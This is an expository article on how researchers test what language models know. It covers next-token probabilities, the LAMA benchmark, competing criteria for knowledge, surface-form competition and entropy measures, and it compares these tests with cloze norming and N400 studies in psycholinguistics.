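# Separating what a language model knows from what it predicts next in tests of factual recall

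## What does it mean to test whether a language model knows a fact?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. Developers train these models to predict the text in enormous collections of writing, and the models pick up facts about the world in the process. Since 2019, researchers have tried to measure how many facts the models pick up, using a method they call factual probing. A tester prompts a model with an unfinished sentence or a question, then examines its answers or the probabilities behind them.

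Testing whether a language model knows a fact is difficult because the model's output is a prediction about text. The model may assign the right word a high probability because it has stored the fact, or because of habits of phrasing or a lucky guess. If the tester chose a poor prompt, the probability may be low even when the model has stored the fact.

### From text to probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, illustrates next-word prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". A model with a vocabulary of only four words might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of entries or more, called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but German tokens tend to be smaller. For example, "Trägheit" (inertia) takes three.

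The network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each token, in this example 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that the values are positive and add up to one. The resulting value for "all" is its next-token probability.

Many answers take more than one token. To find the probability of a whole answer, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place. For a question *q* and an answer *a* made of *n* tokens:

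P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Suppose we ask a model who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and it assigns a probability of 0.40 to "Charles" as the first token and 0.95 to "Darwin" after "Charles". The answer "Charles Darwin" then has a probability of 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38.

To produce text, the system repeatedly picks one token, adds it to the context and computes new probabilities for the next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Most systems sample with a temperature setting, which divides the logits before the softmax step. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 100 gives each of the four words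 a probability of about 0.25.

These choices matter when testing knowledge because the model's output may not be its most probable answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out that a decoding method can make a choice that looks best at one step but leads to a wrong answer, even though the model gives a correct answer a higher probability overall. Suppose that, in the Darwin question, "Alfred" has a probability of 0.45 as the first token and "Wallace" has a probability of 0.60 after it. Greedy decoding then outputs "Alfred Wallace", which has a probability of 0.27, even though "Charles Darwin" has a probability of 0.38.

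The right test also depends on how far the model's training has gone. A base model has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict the next token across billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. It will often answer a question, because its training text contains many questions followed by answers, but it hasn't been trained specifically to do so. Developers then train most models further on instructions paired with good responses, on human preferences between responses, and on reasoning problems with checkable solutions. An unfinished sentence suits a base model well but is a more ambiguous test for a model trained to answer questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) note in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that such a model may continue the sentence plausibly without ever stating the fact.

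### LAMA and the lower bound

Computer scientists stored facts in knowledge bases, such as Wikidata, long before anyone queried language models for them. A knowledge base holds fact triples, each made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). A user leaves a slot blank and the system fills it. Extracting triples from ordinary text is laborious. One program finds the names, another works out which names refer to the same thing, another identifies the relations, and errors accumulate. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked whether one could skip this extraction and query a language model instead. Their benchmark, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), set the pattern for most later factual probing.

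They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing object in a sentence that expresses the fact. To make these sentences, they wrote one template by hand for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then filled in the subject and left the object blank. This produced cloze prompts such as "Dante was born in ___". The largest part of the benchmark, T-REx, covers 41 Wikidata relations with up to 1,000 facts each, for a total of about 34,000. Smaller parts cover people's birthplaces, birth dates and places of death, common-sense statements such as "ravens can fly", and 305 quiz-like questions that the team rewrote as statements with a gap.

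They tried six models. The strongest was BERT, which, unlike the left-to-right models described above, fills a gap using the words on both sides. Each model ranked the same list of about 21,000 tokens as candidates for the gap. The models' own vocabularies ranged from about 30,000 to 800,000 tokens, and the right token is harder to rank first among more candidates, so sharing a list made the comparison fairer. A model scored one if the right object came first and zero if it did not, a measure called precision at one. Where several objects were correct, as with the neighbours of a country, the researchers removed all but the one being tested from the list before ranking.

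Petroni and colleagues included only facts whose object is a single token. Generating longer answers would have required more choices, such as how to correct for length, and they worried that these choices would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure.

The larger version of BERT ranked the right object first for 32.3% of the T-REx facts, averaged over relations. The figure was 74.5% for one-to-one relations such as *capital of*, and 24.3% for relations where many subjects pair with many objects. The right object was among the top ten about 60% of the time. The scoring sometimes looks harsh. For the party of Gordon Scholes, an Australian politician, the model scored zero because it ranked "Labour" first and "Labor", the spelling in the answer key, fifth.

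Petroni and colleagues also noticed that the same model could do better or worse when a different template was used for the same relation. They took this to mean that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows, and compared the model to a knowledge base. If a knowledge base stores employment under *works-for*, a user who queries *is-working-for* gets nothing back, even though the base contains the fact. Similarly, a model that fails on one template might succeed on another, so it should know at least as many facts as its score indicates.

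This is a good argument about failures, but a lower bound also requires the successes to be genuine, and the argument doesn't establish that. A baseline that ignored the subject and always gave the most common object for the relation scored 22.0% on T-REx, not far below BERT's 32.3%. Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that BERT might have learned which names tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences that state the fact.

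Later work first seemed to confirm the lower bound and then undermined it. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, compared several ways of finding better prompts for the smaller BERT model. The handwritten templates scored 31.1%. Prompts that other researchers had mined from text and paraphrased scored 34.1%, and prompts from an automatic search over tokens scored 42.2%. Some of the automatically found prompts were close to gibberish, such as one for citizenship that contains the phrase "badminton pieces internationally representing". Zhong and colleagues replaced the prompt's words with freely adjustable vectors and reached 48.6%.

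The model was the same throughout, so at face value LAMA had missed many facts. But the automatic methods tune their prompts on other facts of the same type, so the tuned prompts can reflect which answers are common. Zhong and colleagues tuned prompts on a network with random parameters, which has no facts to recall, and the resulting prompts still produced a fair number of correct answers. A higher score from a tuned prompt is therefore not proof of more stored knowledge, and the phrase "lower bound" is safest for prompts that have not been fitted to data.

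A benchmark like LAMA also covers only the facts its makers thought to include, a limit that better prompts cannot fix. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) gets around this by recursively extracting facts from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which produced 100 million triples. These give a far broader picture of the claims the model will generate, but they don't establish which of those claims count as knowledge.

### Four criteria for knowledge

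Researchers now use several criteria for saying that a model knows a fact, and a model can meet one and fail another.

The oldest criterion, used by LAMA, is a single correct answer, but whether a model meets it depends on how the answer is decoded. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, could supply the identifiers of terms in two biomedical catalogues. It used the greedy answer to measure accuracy. To measure "latent knowledge", it drew 50 samples and required only one to be correct. This is reasonable for long numerical identifiers, because a blind guess will almost never be right. It would be useless for a question about continents, because a program choosing uniformly among seven names would pass more than 99.9% of the time.

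Under a stricter criterion, a model that knows a fact should answer correctly however the question is phrased and whether it asks for the subject or the object. Calderon and colleagues asked the model four questions about each fact, two differently worded questions asking for the object and two asking for the subject, and sampled eight responses to each. They count the model as knowing the fact only if more than half of the gradable responses to every question are correct. This standard is demanding, since many people who can name a novel's author could not name the novel when given the author.

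The third criterion is whether the model scores correct answers above plausible wrong ones, regardless of which answer it produces. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the degree to which it does so. On their view, a model that knows where the Empire State Building stands should score both "NYC" and "New York City" above any other city, and one correct output cannot establish that. The criterion also gives partial credit, unlike a right-or-wrong score. But nobody can list every plausible wrong answer, so the result depends on which ones the tester includes.

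The last criterion is based on the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, rather than its output. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a hidden-state probe, to tell from these activations whether a proposed answer is correct. If the probe separates right answers from wrong ones better than the output probabilities do, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge. It is debatable whether information that only a probe can extract counts as something the model *knows*.

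In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) restate five philosophical definitions of knowledge in terms that could apply to a language model. Knowledge may be true belief that fits with the believer's other beliefs, true belief with a justification, a basic state that can't be broken down into belief plus other conditions, belief that arises from intellectual virtue, or the ability to predict reliably. They also asked 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists which definition they preferred and whether language models can know anything.

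One correct cloze answer is not enough to show that a model has a true belief, let alone knowledge. A model might complete "Dante was born in" with "Florence" but "The birthplace of Dante was" with "Rome". Its first answer is true, but it has no settled belief about where Dante was born. Fierro and colleagues therefore propose testing protocols that match the definitions.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes a similar standard from the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein. They hold that attributing a belief to a model should rest on accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and that a single verbal report is not enough. The use condition applies most directly to hidden-state probes, because a classifier may find a pattern in the activations that tracks the truth but has no effect on what the model writes.

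Recognising a correct answer when shown it is a further ability that overlaps with all of these. *The Future of Facts* (2026) criticises earlier research for treating factual knowledge as a single capability and measuring it by recall alone. In the models it examines, recall and recognition emerge at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes. A multiple-choice test and an open question can therefore produce different results for the same model and fact, even if neither test is faulty.

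### Why a wrong answer needs a diagnosis

Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot identify Oasis as the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but be unable to produce it from this question, even though it could answer where Oasis first played. An accuracy score does not distinguish the two cases, and *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) warns that a wrong answer is not definitive evidence that the knowledge is absent from the model's parameters.

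If the model lacks the fact, the developer needs broader training data or a larger model, both of which are expensive. If the model has stored the fact but can't retrieve it, more data of the same kind may do little. It is better to train the model further in using what it has stored, or to let it write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Calderon and colleagues found that most errors in the strongest models they tested were failures of retrieval, so a developer who treated every error as a gap in the training data would usually choose the wrong remedy.

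The choice of criterion also matters for safety. If someone asks a model for sensitive information, gets a wrong answer and concludes that the model does not have it, they are relying on the weakest of the criteria above. Gekhman and colleagues point out that knowledge a model has but does not disclose can surface unexpectedly, exposing sensitive information or producing output that nobody meant to share.

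## What besides knowledge goes into a next-token probability?

The probability that a model gives to a word depends partly on what the model has stored about the world. It also depends on whether a writer would mention that particular thing at that point, and whether they would use that particular word for it. Astrid Lindgren, who wrote *Pippi Longstocking*, was born in 1907 in Vimmerby, a small town in Sweden. Suppose a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with the following probabilities, which are invented:

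| Continuation | Probability | Kind of answer | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 0.40 | year | yes |
| Sweden | 0.20 | country | yes |
| Vimmerby | 0.12 | town | yes |
| Stockholm | 0.08 | town | no |
| everything else | 0.20 | mixed | unknown |

If the expected answer is "Vimmerby", the model fails under the scoring rule that Petroni and colleagues used for LAMA, because it ranks "1907" first. But the three true completions have a combined probability of 0.72, and Vimmerby's share of the probability given to the two towns is 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.60. The failure is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't know Lindgren's birthplace. The 0.60 is only weak evidence that it does, since the figure depends on which towns one compares. If the remaining probability included 0.05 for Gothenburg, Vimmerby's share among the three towns would be 0.48.

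### A sum over messages

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formula for the probability of a whole sentence. They imagine a writer who has a message in mind and puts it into words, sometimes with a grammatical error:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here *s* is the sentence, *m* is the message, and *g* is 1 if the writer follows the rules of grammar and 0 if not. The sum runs over all messages and both values of *g*. P(m) is high for messages people often want to convey. "He went to the store" and "Cordelia went to the store" are equally good English, but the first is more probable because writers more often have something to say about a "he" than about a Cordelia.

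Hu and colleagues treat each way of phrasing a thought as a separate message, which keeps the mathematics simple. Factual probing needs the thought and the phrasing apart. For a continuation *w* after a context *c*, the same idea gives:

P(w | c) = Σ P(k | c) × P(a | k, c) × P(w | a, c)

The first factor is the probability that the text goes on to give an answer of kind *k*, such as a year or a town. The second is the probability of a particular answer *a*, given that kind. The third is the probability that a writer who means *a* will use the words *w*. If Vimmerby and Stockholm are the only possible towns and each has a single name, the formula gives "Vimmerby" a probability of 0.20 × 0.60 × 1 = 0.12.

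A tester who wants to know whether the model has stored Lindgren's birthplace needs the middle factor, but the output gives only the product of all three. The middle factor also reflects more than knowledge, since a model can favour a town because the person's name sounds Swedish. The formula describes how text comes about, and a network need not settle on a message before it computes its probabilities. Even so, the probabilities of a model that predicts text well will reflect all three factors.

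Grammar enters through the third. "Lindgren was a" can grammatically be followed by "writer" but not by "author", whatever the model has stored about Lindgren. But other influences can outweigh grammar. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the correct "The moons emerge". They expect messages about a single moon to be more common. When they pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English datasets, no score based on probability separated them well. The area under the curve, 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation, never exceeded 0.75. Yet when they compared sentences within matched pairs, which are supposed to differ only in grammar, the models gave the grammatical one the higher probability about 80% of the time.

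The same reasoning applies to facts. Comparing two towns keeps the kind of answer fixed, so Vimmerby's probability of 0.60 when the only alternative is Stockholm is more informative than its probability of 0.12 across the whole vocabulary.

### Which answer the sentence calls for

Many prompts in factual benchmarks allow more than one kind of answer. *InforMask* (2022) gives examples from the LAMA benchmark. In "Laurent Casanova was a ___ politician", the blank could be a nationality or a political leaning. For "Antoine Coypel was born in ___", LAMA accepts only "Paris", so a model was marked wrong for an arguably correct answer at a different level of detail.

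Huang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Can Language Models Be Specific?*, measured how models choose between levels of detail. J. K. Rowling was born in Yate, which is in Gloucestershire, which is in England, and any of the three truthfully completes "J. K. Rowling was born in". The researchers used chains like this from Wikidata to build more than 20,000 tests, each with a finer and a coarser answer, and checked which answer the models gave a higher probability. Averaged over five relations, models favored the finer answer in 57% to 63% of cases, depending on the model, where 50% would mean no preference. For the locations of places, such as Toronto in Ontario or in Canada, the figure was only 42% to 50%.

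With the subject hidden, leaving only "is located in" with a gap on either side, the finer location won between 4% and 23% of the time. Much of the preference for the coarser answer thus comes from the phrase itself, even when the model has no particular place to recall. This preference will lower a model's score on a benchmark whose answer key lists provinces and raise it on one whose key lists countries.

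Gekhman and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only four relations (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author), because each question about them has a single, unambiguous answer that is hard to guess. Their results therefore cover a narrow range of facts.

### Which words express the answer

Surface-form competition occurs when different wordings of the same answer divide the probability between them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with a question from a test of common sense: what should a human use to submerge himself in water? The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle", and only the whirlpool bath makes sense. But a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not one of the options. "Whirlpool bath" may then get less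 probability than "puddle".

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, turned this into a quantity. For each listed answer ℓ, let G(ℓ) be the set of all strings that mean the same thing, including ℓ itself. The amount of competition for a question *x* is then:

SFC = Σ [P(G(ℓ) | x) − P(ℓ | x)]

We usually can't compute the competition directly, because we can't list every string in G(ℓ). But it can't exceed the total probability outside the listed answers, and it can't change the model's choice if that probability is smaller than the gap between the two leading answers. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if all of those strings meant "puddle", "puddle" would total only 0.45.

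Vimmerby's lead over Stockholm is less secure, because the gap is 0.04 and 0.20 of the probability is unexamined. If 0.05 of that belonged to "the Swedish capital", Stockholm's total would be 0.13, which is higher than Vimmerby's.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found that how often this competition affects predictions depends mostly on the prompt. When they listed the options in the prompt and added two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of models trained to follow instructions, on each of three datasets. A cloze prompt lacks this protection because it doesn't list the options.

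*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) offers a way to report such results. The tester declares in advance which meanings count, adds up the probabilities of each meaning's wordings, and rescales the totals to sum to 1. The probability that falls outside the declared meanings is the "unexpressed mass". For the two towns, the report would give 0.60 and 0.40 with an unexpressed mass of 0.80, which shows that the comparison rests on only 0.20 of the model's probability.

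This competition between synonyms comes from training. When a training text reads "this sticker can be placed", the usual objective rewards the model only for the probability it gives to "placed", and any probability it gives to "attached" counts against it. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) proposes to reward the total probability of all words that would mean the same in that sentence. This would put less pressure on the model to concentrate its probability on one word. Scoring by a single word would then be even less reliable, because the model could know the answer and still divide its probability among several synonyms.

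Language models give common wordings of an answer more probability than rare ones. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but Holtzman and colleagues found that "Canada" gets the higher probability if the tester replaces "USA" with "U.S. of A.". Frequency also affects the choice between different answers. In tests by Huang and colleagues, always picking the rarer word gave the more specific answer for 86% of birthplaces and 95% of locations. A model that favours common words will therefore tend to name the country rather than a more specific place.

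Some of this leaning doesn't depend on the question. Holtzman and colleagues also scored answers with the question removed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters then scored 62.2%, and one with 6.7 billion scored 37.8%. Without a question, each model gives the same answer every time. The two scores add up to 100%, so the smaller model always gave the more common correct answer and the larger one always gave the less common one. With the question and passage restored, the models scored 58.5% and 61.0%, both below the 62.2% that a program would score by always giving the more common answer.

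Length lowers an answer's probability because each additional token multiplies that probability by at most one. Hu and colleagues point out that grammatical sentences have no maximum length, so any ungrammatical sentence is more probable than infinitely many grammatical ones. Testers can correct for length and answer frequency, but the corrections have side effects.

The probability of a next token also depends on how the text is divided into tokens. Suppose "Vimmerby" is split into "Vim" and "merby", and the model gives "Vim" a probability of 0.15 and "merby" a probability of 0.80 after it. The product is the 0.12 from the example, but a tester who looks only at the first token gets 0.15, which includes every other continuation that starts with "Vim". The error is larger for a first token like "New", which York, Delhi and Zealand all share. Adding the probabilities of "New York" and "New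 York City" counts the second one twice, because the first already includes it. Wiegreffe and colleagues assume for their bound that no answer is the beginning of another.

Capitalization and spacing also affect next-token probabilities. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) treats "Paris" and "PARIS" as competing surface forms, and it keeps prompt formatting consistent and matches leading spaces to limit the effect. In many vocabularies, "Paris" with a space before it is a different token from "Paris" without one, so a stray space at the end of a prompt can change the result.

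### Why entropy does not measure knowledge

Since so much depends on which word one looks up, it is tempting to use the shape of the whole distribution instead. Pezeshkpour (2023), in *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, proposed two such measures. The first is entropy, which is higher the more evenly the probability is spread:

H = −Σ P(w) log P(w)

Entropy, measured in bits when logarithms are to base 2, is 0 if one word has all the probability and 2.32 bits if five options are equally likely. Pezeshkpour compares the entropy before and after supplying the fact, either by further training or in the prompt, as in "Barack Obama is married to Michelle Obama. Barack Obama is married to". If the entropy hardly changes, the model presumably knew the fact already.

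Entropy ignores which word is on top. Exchange the probabilities of Vimmerby and Stockholm, and the entropy stays the same. Pezeshkpour therefore added KL-divergence, which compares two distributions word by word. With P as the distribution before the model receives the fact and Q as the one after:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

To test the measures, Pezeshkpour trained BERT and T5 on facts whose right answers they had ranked low, and cut more words from the training sentence for each successive fact. The models should then know the facts with fuller sentences better. The rank of the right answer identified the better-known of two facts 51.6% of the time for BERT and 30.9% for T5. Entropy did so 72.2% of the time for BERT and 66.4% for T5, and KL-divergence 74.5% for BERT and 67.8% for T5.

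Those are clear gains over ranking in an artificial setting, but neither measure works well on the Lindgren prompt. If "everything else" counts as one option, the entropy is 2.12 bits, close to the maximum for five options, although most of the probability is on true completions. Suppose that a model told of Lindgren's birthplace moves to 0.90 for Vimmerby, 0.03 for 1907, 0.02 for Sweden, 0.01 for Stockholm and 0.04 for the rest. The KL-divergence is 2.51 bits. If the model had started with the probabilities of Vimmerby and Stockholm swapped, wrongly favouring Stockholm, it would be 2.77 bits. In both cases, 2.16 bits come from the drop in "1907" and "Sweden", so the score mainly reflects how ambiguous the prompt was before the tester supplied the answer.

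Another approach is to group answers by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups. This measure, called semantic entropy, deals with surface-form competition but still can't distinguish a correct answer from a mistake made with high confidence. A model that assigns Stockholm a probability of 0.95 has very low entropy and is wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the cases where a model repeats one answer in every sample are errors. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that most methods for measuring uncertainty capture only how consistent a model is with itself.

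A model can give a wrong answer with low entropy even when it has the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, put each in a new setting, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and many correct answers fell below it. Chance doesn't explain the confident errors well. For a Llama model on one set of trivia questions, those from two different settings overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for randomly chosen errors.

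High entropy is just as ambiguous when a question has several right answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) presents 539 questions in three versions: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer. "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two right answers, and a well-informed model might give each a probability of 0.5. In general, *N* equally good answers get 1/*N* each, so the uncertainty of each is log *N*, however much the model knows. The paper tests 16 measures of uncertainty on five models. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal, semantic entropy's score for flagging wrong answers fell from 0.589 on the single-answer questions to 0.429 on those with several answers. On the vague questions, the models usually picked one interpretation and answered confidently, so their uncertainty was too low.

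In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove that when a question can have several right answers, no formula that uses only a model's output distribution can determine its knowledge gap. They define this gap as the KL-divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's own, with answers grouped by meaning. If only one answer is right, the gap is −log of the probability the model gives it, and high entropy guarantees a large gap. If several can be right, high entropy no longer guarantees this. For any distribution a model might produce over *K* answers, the gap is zero under one possible true distribution and at least log *K* under another.

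Their definition needs a true distribution, which they estimate by counting how often question and answer occur together in text. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, these counts give Elsa a probability of 0.67 and Anna 0.33. A model that almost always answered "Elsa" would be right every time, yet its knowledge gap would grow without limit as the probability of "Anna" approached zero. The proof holds for any true distribution, but a gap measured from text counts partly reflects how often people write about each princess.

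## How does cloze norming separate predictability from comprehension?

Psychologists who study reading have much the same problem as someone interpreting next-token probabilities. Most people easily read the word "butter" in "He spread the warm bread with butter", but this may be because they expected the word or because the finished sentence makes sense. To separate the two, experimenters use cloze norming. Before using a sentence in an experiment, they measure how strongly it leads people to expect a particular word. The method grew out of a test of how hard a text is to read.

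### Taylor's cloze procedure

Wilson Taylor introduced the cloze procedure in 1953 as an alternative to readability formulas. Špetla and Foltýnek (2026), in *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing*, explain that these formulas count features like sentence length and short words, whereas Taylor thought readability also depends on what readers already know and expect. In the usual version, a tester takes a passage of about 300 words, leaves the first and last sentences intact, and deletes words from the rest at a fixed interval, such as every fifth or seventh word. Readers then guess each missing word. The tester counts only the original words as correct, and the more of them readers restore, the more readable the passage.

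The word "cloze" comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychology term for people's tendency to see a broken circle as whole. McKamey (2006), in *Getting Closure on Cloze*, quotes Taylor's example "Chickens cackle and ___ quack", which almost anyone can complete. Filling in missing words may have little in common with completing shapes, though. McKamey gave 48 learners of English a cloze test and eight other tests, and found that grammar and reading scores predicted cloze performance but scores on nonverbal tests of closure did not.

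Because the interval is fixed, the tester doesn't choose which words to delete, and the blanks sample all kinds of words roughly in proportion to their frequency in the passage. Taylor contrasted this with school sentence-completion exams, which gauge "knowledge of specific and more or less independent points of information" (quoted in Matuschak's reading notes, *Taylor, W. L. (1953). “Cloze Procedure”*), so the examiner picks the deleted words deliberately. By that distinction, "Dante was born in ___" is an exam question, not a cloze item. Research on cloze tests is still relevant to factual probing, since both involve filling a gap from its context, but a result about randomly chosen gaps may not hold for gaps that an examiner picked.

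Three years later, in *Recent Developments in the Use of “Cloze Procedure”*, Taylor (1956) proposed using the same blanks to compare readers instead of texts, as an index of their comprehension, intelligence and knowledge. If a score rises with all three, we can't tell from a high score which of them helped the reader.

### Norming a sentence

Researchers who study sentence processing use the procedure differently. They delete one word from each sentence and want to know about the word, not the reader. Quante, Bölte and Zwitserlood (2018), in *Dissociating predictability, plausibility and possibility of sentence continuations in reading*, wrote pairs of German sentences and cut each pair off just before a particular noun. They then asked 36 volunteers to supply the first noun that came to mind and fitted the context. German articles reveal the gender of the noun that follows, so every fragment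 ended with the masculine, feminine and neuter articles together, which left all nouns possible. For each word, the researchers computed:

cloze probability = number of people who gave the word ÷ number of people who answered

For example, if 27 of the 36 volunteers complete a sentence with "cast", the cloze probability of "cast" is 0.75. The cloze probability of the most common completion measures how constraining the sentence is. Quante and colleagues kept only sentence pairs in which this value was at least 0.50, then showed the completed sentences to other people in the main experiment. Other experimenters use cloze probabilities to match two sets of sentences, so that the sets are equally predictable but differ in some other respect.

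The norming group must be separate from the main participants because people who have completed a sentence have already thought of its likely ending. Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke (2026), in *Explaining away the impossible*, normed their sentences with a separate group of 90 people. But they also had the main participants complete every sentence at the start of the session, to allow comparison with a later study of language learners. Because the main participants therefore encountered the predictable words twice, the researchers ruled out comparing those words directly with the unpredictable ones.

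Cloze probability has a coarse scale. With 100 respondents, the lowest value above zero is 0.01, from a single person, and nothing between 0 and 0.01 can be measured. With 36 respondents, the lowest value above zero is 1/36, or about 0.028. A value of zero doesn't show that nobody would ever give the word. If 1% of the population would give it, the probability that none of 100 respondents does is:

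(1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If 1% of the population would give a word, the probability that none of 36 respondents gives it is 0.70. If none of 100 respondents gives a word, the data are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to 3% of the population giving it. For 36 respondents, the limit is 8%. Two words that an experimenter has "matched" at zero can therefore differ greatly in predictability.

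### The N400 brain response

Many experiments with normed sentences record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers align the recordings to the moment the critical word appears, then average them over many sentences. The averaged signal includes a negative wave called the N400, which is largest between about 300 and 400 milliseconds later (Naumann and Petersen, 2021, *A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400*). Kutas and Hillyard discovered the N400 in 1980, when they found that it was larger if the bread sentence ended in "socks" instead of "butter".

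A word can produce a large N400 even in a sentence that makes sense. For example, "dog" in "Don't touch the wet dog" produces a larger N400 than "paint" in "Don't touch the wet paint". In general, the lower a word's cloze probability, the larger the N400, and some studies report correlations of 0.8 or more. But words with the same low cloze probability can still produce N400s of different sizes. Naumann and Petersen discuss a story about making a hotel look like a tropical resort, in which someone plants rows of "palms", "pines" or "tulips" along the driveway. "Tulips" produces a larger N400 than "pines", although the two words have the same low cloze probability.

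One explanation is that readers expect certain features, such as height, and pines have more of these features than tulips. Another is that the N400 also reflects plausibility, and a driveway lined with pines makes more sense than one lined with tulips. A third is that more people may have thought of "pines" than of "tulips", but too few for the norming to detect on such a coarse scale.

### Holding predictability constant

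Experimenters measure plausibility by showing people the completed sentence and asking how well it fits what they know about the world. Quante and colleagues had eight people rate plausibility from 1 to 5. The same people also rated how possible the described event was in real life, on a scale from 1 to 4.

Predictability and plausibility usually go together. "Bicycle" is both more predictable and more plausible than "elephant" as an ending for "You never forget how to ride a". Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke note that the two are especially hard to separate at intermediate values, so experimenters hold one at an extreme and vary the other. In practice, they keep cloze probability close to zero and compare plausible endings with implausible ones. Comparisons that need a predictable but implausible ending are hardly possible, because a word that most people give as the ending is almost always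 plausible.

Quante and colleagues gave each of 150 contexts three endings. In one context, Alice breaks her leg on a hiking holiday, and the doctor puts it in a "cast", a "wheelchair" or a "bird" for ten weeks. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 32 students as they read the critical sentences word by word. No student saw the same context twice. The last three columns show average voltages in microvolts. A more negative value in the first of these columns means a larger N400.

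| Ending | Cloze probability | Plausibility (1–5) | N400 | Late response, back of head | Late response, left front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected ("cast") | 0.77 | 4.68 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Unexpected but plausible ("wheelchair") | below 0.01 | 2.96 | −1.54 | 1.38 | 1.91 |
| Implausible ("bird") | below 0.01 | 1.05 | −2.89 | 3.09 | 1.51 |

The N400 grew at each step down the table. Between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds, implausible endings produced a stronger positive voltage at the back of the head than the other two, while "cast" and "wheelchair" endings did not differ reliably there. At the left front of the head, "wheelchair" endings produced a stronger positive voltage than "cast" endings. DeLong and colleagues had earlier found much the same pattern in English.

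The comparison between "wheelchair" and "bird" endings is the most informative because both have cloze probabilities near zero. The brain responses still differed, so something other than measured predictability affected them, and plausibility is the obvious candidate. The "cast" and "wheelchair" endings differ in predictability, but also by 1.7 points in plausibility, so we cannot attribute the difference in the N400 to either factor alone.

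The team also split the implausible endings into possible ones, such as buying a pig to save space in a small room, and impossible ones. They had predicted that only impossible endings would produce the late response at the back of the head, but both kinds did, at 2.95 and 3.16 microvolts. The two kinds seemed to differ at the front of the head, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A further analysis of word properties found an effect only of word length.

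Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke kept the last word the same and changed the rest of the sentence, so the word's length and frequency could not explain any difference. "Bike" was the predictable end of a sentence about getting more fresh air, an unpredictable but plausible end to "When it rained, he liked to go to work by", and an implausible end to "Every evening he wrote his thoughts in his". The cloze probability had to be above 0.8 in the predictable sentences and below 0.02 in the unpredictable but plausible ones, which means that at most one of the 90 respondents gave the word.

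The researchers analysed data from 38 students, who pressed a button to reveal each word and then judged whether the sentence was possible in principle. The unpredictable but plausible sentences took longest to read, although the researchers had expected the implausible ones to. They estimated that students spent about 6% less time on the last word when it was implausible than when it was unpredictable but plausible, and about 24% less on the full stop after it. In a later memory test, the students recognised 75% of the unpredictable but plausible words and 56% of the implausible ones.

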